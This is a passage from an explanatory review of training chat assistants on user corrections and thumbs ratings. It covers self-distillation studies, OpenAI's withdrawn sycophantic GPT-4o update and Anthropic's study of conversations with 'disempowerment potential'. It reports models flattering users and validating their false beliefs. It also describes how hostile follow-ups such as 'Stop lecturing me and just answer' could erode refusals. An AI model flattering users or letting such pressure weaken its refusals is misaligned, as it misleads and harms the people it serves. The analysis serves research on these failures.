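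The method also adapted a model to individual tastes, though only with simulated users. One simulated user wanted short, casual answers for beginners. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the user switched to the opposite taste, the model adapted. But the same Qwen3-8B model simulated the user and judged the answers, and its judging instructions were to consider only that user's taste and ignore factual accuracy. Real users state their preferences less consistently and care whether the answer is right.

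*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that assistants trained with more realistic simulated users did better on requests from real conversations. Training with one of the simulators seemed to improve how the assistant dealt with people but had little effect on how well it solved problems.

### Feedback that fits the answer

Two later studies suggest that self-distillation works best with comments tied closely to the original answer. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on 282 math problems with three kinds of feedback, then had it attempt 30 new problems 12 times each.

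| Feedback during training | Correct attempts |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer was right | 19.7% |
| A complete correct solution | 30.6% |
| A critique of the model's own steps | 35.8% |

The complete solution contained everything the model needed, but it used different wording and often a different approach. In the examples that Kara and Ersoy examined, the model therefore learned to avoid much of its own text, including correct steps. The critique repeated the correct steps word for word and changed only the faulty ones, so training mainly penalized the mistake. When the critic wrote that a step was correct without repeating it, training again discouraged correct text.

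In the treaty case, this suggests that a user who writes "It was 1648" may teach the model more precisely than one who pastes in a better summary from elsewhere. But the critic in this study was a stronger model that had been given the correct solution. The researchers also chose the best point in training separately for each measure, using the same 30 test problems, which inflates the scores somewhat.

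Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, found a more serious version of the problem in agents that complete tasks over many steps. When the teaching version of the model saw a full successful demonstration at every step, training left the agent worse than before. The training rewarded actions copied from the demonstration even when they didn't suit the agent's situation. In their proposed remedy, HINT, a model reviews the finished attempt and writes a short comment on each step.

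### Why the results differ

The disagreement between Liu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues probably stems in large part from which model wrote the new answers. Liu and colleagues used a model stronger than those they were training, so every fresh answer was already useful training data, and the complaint had to add enough to outweigh any faults the revised answers kept from the old ones. Jin and colleagues used Llama to write both the fresh and the revised answers, so the complaint was the main source of new information.

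Filtering is another likely cause. Liu and colleagues trained on the revised answers without removing the bad ones. Their scorer had often rated the original answer above the revision, so a filter like the one Jin and colleagues used might have removed a large share of the revisions. Jin and colleagues also gave the model a profile of the user, which lets it learn that one person wants vegan recipes without suggesting them to everyone.

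The training method also matters. Jin and colleagues got better results from teaching a model to prefer one answer to another than from having it imitate the better one. Liu and colleagues used imitation. Self-distillation also avoids imitation, which may be why Qwen3-4B could learn from conversations whose answers would have been harmful to copy.

The starting model affects how large any gain looks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues began with models that couldn't yet chat, which could learn a lot from ordinary chat answers. A model that already follows instructions well has less room to improve and can decline further. Kleine Buening and colleagues think their method works best when the model can reliably interpret the follow-up. That would explain why the smaller Qwen model got worse on hard prompts, but not why it gained the most on AlpacaEval.

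Finally, the tests measure different things. A model that learns to guess what users left unsaid may do well on short questions and badly on detailed ones. A test that imitates particular users will favor answers tailored to them. Nearly all the evaluations relied on LLM judges, which can miss that an error was corrected when the two answers also differ in style. The results could therefore understate the benefit of corrections or count a change of style as an improvement.

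### Wrong, personal and hostile corrections

If a user wrongly insists that the Treaty of Münster dates from 1658, a rewriting method would put the false date into the new answer and train on it, unless a filter caught the mistake. A reward model can catch it only if it has learned the correct date.

With self-distillation, the damage should depend on how easily a user's mistaken correction changes the model's answer. If the model still favors 1648 after seeing the message, the probability of that date is similar with and without the message, so training changes little. If the message makes the model favor the user's date, training penalizes the correct one. The prompt makes this more likely because it instructs the model to let the message guide its answer. Training could therefore teach a sycophantic model to repeat its users' mistakes.

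Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated messages have little effect. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27\*4?", the signal was close to zero throughout the email. A false correction, however, is about the answer and would produce a strong signal.

Corrections that reflect personal preferences can conflict when everyone shares one model. Jin and colleagues estimated from the profiles of 5,000 WildChat users that 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred long, informative ones. A model that learned from every request to "make it shorter" would please the first group but give the second shorter answers than they want. User profiles or separate copies of the model can prevent this, but they don't help new users, who have no history.

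Some users want the model to behave badly. If a model refuses a dangerous request and the user replies, "Stop lecturing me and just answer", the model may be more likely to comply with that message in its context, and self-distillation would then weaken the refusal. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and that repeated interaction could steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behavior. They suggest adding principles to the prompt on how to interpret feedback, but they didn't test this. None of these training studies planted hostile corrections to measure the harm they would do.

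Training on follow-up messages also raises a question of consent. WildChat's users agreed to share their logs, but someone who corrects a chatbot's account of their illness or their employment contract may not expect the message to train a product. Corrections are especially likely to contain private facts, because users often supply what the chatbot couldn't have known. A rewritten answer may include those facts, and a model trained on it could later repeat them to someone else. Liu and colleagues mention this risk. User profiles increase the risk by gathering details from many conversations in one place.

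Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and rules on how developers use such data. Kongsilp's approach would avoid sending messages to the developer, because the small model and the program that reads users' reactions could both run on the user's device. The developer would then have no central record of what the model had learned from each user, so mistakes in what it had learned would be harder to find.

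## Deployed products: what happened when ratings guided them

In April 2025, OpenAI released to all users a version of ChatGPT's main model trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The company explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). They are the best public record of what can happen when ratings help train a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

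### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, a new use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

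OpenAI says that the updated model not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

- **Tests on fixed sets of questions** generally looked good. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.
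- **A/B tests**, which gave the new model to a small number of users, suggested that they liked it. These tests track thumbs, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use the product.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

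OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed because they relied partly on thumbs ratings, which had also been used to train the model. The other two measures were probably biased in a similar way, since Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred flattering advisers.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

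User feedback helped reveal the problem, though it had also been the reason for the release. OpenAI doesn't say whether the later feedback was thumbs ratings, written complaints or public criticism. Written complaints seem more likely, because a few people can describe a change in the chatbot's character while most users still click thumbs-up.

### What OpenAI established and what it believed

People often cite this episode as proof that training on thumbs makes a model sycophantic. OpenAI's own account is more cautious:

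| Statement | How firmly OpenAI puts it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs | Fact about its own training |
| The released model was noticeably more sycophantic | Observed after release |
| Users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model | Measured, but without published figures |
| Each of the changes may have contributed once combined | "Early assessment" |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check | Belief |
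| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

To find out how much the thumbs reward mattered, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it and compare the two models. Neither post reports such a test.

An invented example shows why the explanation about the main reward signal is plausible. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while thumbs ratings score the flattering answer two points above the honest one. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and thumbs ratings have 10%, the honest answer scores 0.7 points higher overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. The ratings are equally biased in both cases, but they do harm only when they have enough weight. This would explain how a signal that OpenAI calls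 often useful could contribute to a bad result.

The posts also differ about what was new. The earlier one describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI trains its models and says this update focused too much on short-term feedback. The later one calls the reward based on thumbs ratings an addition. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, but neither post explains the difference.

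OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its standard review and to give expert testers more say. It also said that problems such as deception or unreliability would now block a release even if A/B tests looked good, and that some users could try new models early and comment on them. It said it would change how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily, though it did not promise to stop training on thumbs. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction could help with advice people come to regret, but may not help with flattery, which can keep people satisfied for a long time.

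### How users rated risky conversations with Claude

OpenAI published no figures on how users rated the sycophantic model, but Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published some on a related problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't tell whether any harm had followed.

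A chatbot might confirm a user's belief that the government is spying on them, declare that a user's partner is "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends word for word. The researchers classified conversations as follows:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with no relevant risk, such as ordinary coding help. This left 110,233 of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.
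2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe" for each of the three risks.
3. When a risk was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

Severe cases were rare, and Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate cases were more common, and about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind.

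These rates are approximate. When the researchers checked Opus against one person's labels on 50 conversations, it matched the label exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". In a separate check, the first step wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that had a moderate or severe risk.

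To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used the same method on 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three risks, conversations at the moderate or severe level had a higher thumbs-up rate than that, though the paper shows the size of the difference only in a chart.

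Part of the difference may come from timing. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from about 78% before June 2025 to 83% from then on. Risky conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025, so their ratings would tend to beat the overall average even if users didn't care about the risk. Timing could explain a gap of three or four points at most. The researchers say the pattern was consistent across topics, but they don't report comparing conversations from the same month.

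Rated conversations also seem to be about three times as likely as ordinary ones to involve personal or otherwise sensitive matters. In a sample of 5,000 rated conversations, the first step kept about 22% for closer study, compared with 7% of ordinary conversations, though the two samples come from different periods. A developer who trains on ratings gives extra weight to the kind of conversation in which approval is least reliable.

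### When users had acted on the advice

Ratings looked different in conversations with signs that the harm had occurred:

| Conversations | Share of thumbs-up compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Risk of false beliefs, borrowed judgments or unwise actions | Higher for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had taken on a judgment that wasn't their own | Substantially lower |
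| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Substantially lower |

People may approve of bad advice until they follow it, but the pattern in the ratings comes partly from the classification method. Opus identified harmful actions largely by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who write such things are likely to click thumbs-down. The signs of a false belief included praise, such as "you've opened my eyes". In both cases, the rating mostly agrees with what the user had already written.

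The result for borrowed judgments is especially uncertain. The researchers couldn't find any clear cases to check that part of the classification, and Opus detected none in the 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

Still, the pattern fits the theory that users can't report errors they believe. People who now believe in a conspiracy see no error to report, whereas people who regret a message they sent can complain if they come back.

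Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers would score risky answers higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 answers for each of 360 invented conversations designed to invite risky answers. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest barely changed the share of risky ones. A reward model trained on broader judgments may therefore have less of the bias that appears in users' ratings, but it doesn't correct the problem.

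One of their examples suggests that some of the answers they classed as risky were good. An overwhelmed user with a report due, who hadn't eaten all day, asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both answers said to eat first. The reward model gave 0.84 to the one that gave direct orders and −0.14 to the one that ended by asking what sounded doable. The researchers classed the direct answer as disempowering, but many people in that situation would reasonably prefer it, so a high rating for such an answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

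### Estimating satisfaction from what users write next

Few users click a thumb, so companies also use language models to estimate satisfaction from the conversation. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to label each exchange "Good", "Bad" or "Unknown" based on the user's follow-up messages. Good exchanges were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

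GPT-5's labels agreed poorly with the most common human label, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.14 on 149 messages from WildChat. The human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, with an average kappa of 0.20. By comparison, a smaller model reached 0.83 when labeling whether a message was work-related. Agreement may have been low partly because the annotators saw the user's messages but not the chatbot's answers. A message like "Make it shorter" is hard to interpret without knowing how long the answer was.

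Chatterji and colleagues also compared the labels with the ratings on about 60,000 answers that users had also replied to. Users gave 86% of these answers a thumbs-up. After a thumbs-up, the user's next message was 9.5 times as likely to be labeled Good as Bad. After a thumbs-down, the two labels were about equally likely.

The classifier recognizes approval fairly well but is poor at finding the answers that users disliked. Out of 1,000 rated answers, 860 would have a thumbs-up and 140 a thumbs-down. If every follow-up were either Good or Bad, about 82 Bad messages would follow a thumbs-up and about 70 a thumbs-down, so more than half of the apparent complaints would come from people who had clicked thumbs-up. Allowing for Unknown messages, which were split about evenly between the two ratings, raises that proportion further.

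Some of these conflicts between a rating and the user's next message are probably errors by GPT-5, but in others the user may have meant both. A user may like most of an answer, click thumbs-up and then ask for a correction. Another may click thumbs-down and politely move on to the next task.

Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) present SPUR, a Microsoft method that combines thumbs ratings with the text of conversations, in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*. According to *RUBICON* (2024), a model looked for signs of satisfaction in Bing Copilot conversations with a thumbs-up and signs of dissatisfaction in those with a thumbs-down. It turned these signs into a checklist, which it can use to score conversations that nobody rated. Lin and colleagues report that SPUR is more accurate than methods that compare numerical summaries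 of the text, and a developer can see which signs produced each score.

SPUR can estimate thumbs ratings for users who never click, but it can't check whether the original ratings were right. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, SPUR's checklist will probably include the things flattered people say. Shi and colleagues used a very similar list, which counts users as satisfied when they follow the chatbot's advice or share more personal details. A user who sent a partner the message that Claude wrote would meet both conditions.

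The different checks make it hard to compare these methods:

| Method | What the researchers compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier | Human labels on 149 messages | Kappa of 0.14 |
| OpenAI's classifier | About 60,000 thumbs | Matched most thumbs-up but only about half of thumbs-down |
| SPUR | Labelled conversations, with thumbs as the labels for Bing Copilot | More accurate than earlier methods |
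| Shi and colleagues' checklist | Human experts | Kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction |

The experts in the last row worked from the same checklist as the model, which probably helps explain why they agreed much more often than OpenAI's annotators did. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports even better agreement, with people confirming a model's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases. But that model mainly graded the quality of the answers rather than how the user felt about them.

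Researchers also disagree about what an ordinary follow-up means. The five-point scale in *BoRP* (2026) gives 4 points when a user asks a related question, on the grounds that people build on answers they accept. Liu and colleagues counted "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a complaint, but the user who wrote it might count as satisfied on the *BoRP* scale.

### What companies say about learning from feedback

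In its April 2025 post, OpenAI says that it trains its models partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It says less about written feedback. Its usage study left out people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, which implies that other people's messages, including their corrections, may be used, but OpenAI doesn't explain how. It also said that users would be able to give real-time feedback to shape their own conversations, which would suit personal preferences better than retraining a model that everyone shares.

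When a Claude user clicks a thumb, Anthropic receives the full text of the conversation without the user's name. The click can therefore carry much more than one bit of information, because the text includes any corrections the user has already written. Sharma, McCain and colleagues warn that ratings could create bad incentives if developers used them to train reward models, but they don't say whether Anthropic does so.

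Gupta, Sadighi and Nayyar of Amazon argue in *From Metrics to Meaning* that thumbs ratings are a useful measure because they give direct insight into users' experience. They say nobody knows how well automatic scores, such as those for whether an answer sticks to its sources, reflect users' satisfaction.

Coding tools can record whether a programmer accepts, edits or rejects a suggestion, a signal that none of these statements covers. Programmers make one of these choices for most suggestions, so nonresponse bias should be smaller than with thumbs, and an edit shows what the programmer wanted instead. But programmers may accept code before they test it, and Baumann and colleagues found that much of the code that coding agents write never reaches the saved version. A tool trained only to have its suggestions accepted might also learn to offer safe, obvious ones and leave the hard parts to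 the programmer.

### Ratings as an alarm

Ratings can be a good warning that something has broken, even when they are a poor goal for training. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A failed search tool, a sudden rise in refusals or answers in the wrong language would annoy users whether or not they like flattery. Ratings can reveal such faults even if nobody thought to test for them.

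The faster ratings come in, the sooner a real fall in the thumbs-up share can be detected. Suppose that share is normally 80%. With 500 ratings, it typically varies by about 1.8 percentage points by chance, which could hide a real fall of two points. With 10,000 ratings, it varies by only about 0.4 points, so the same fall would stand out.

Judging from OpenAI's traffic figures and its sample of rated answers, very roughly one answer in a thousand gets both a rating and a reply. At that rate, a service needs ten million answers to collect 10,000 such ratings. ChatGPT, which received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, would collect them in about six minutes. A service with 100,000 answers a day would need 100 days, so it would do better to read its users' complaints.

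Claude's thumbs-up share fell enough in September 2025 to warrant such an alarm. It was 83.5% in August, 81.2% in September and 83.7% in October. With almost 43,000 ratings sampled each month, chance can't plausibly explain the dip. Sharma, McCain and colleagues don't discuss it, and one can't tell from the totals alone whether the model got worse, a feature failed or different people were clicking. To find out, someone would have to examine the conversations, where users may have volunteered corrections that identify the fault.

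A developer should also investigate an unexpected rise in approval. The users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to like it, so an alarm triggered only by falling approval would not have gone off. Breaking the ratings down by topic would help. If approval rises for personal advice but not for coding or factual questions, the model may have become more flattering without becoming more useful.

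Ratings become much less useful for detecting problems once the developer also trains on them. Setting aside some users' ratings for measurement doesn't fix this if those users enjoy flattery as much as everyone else.
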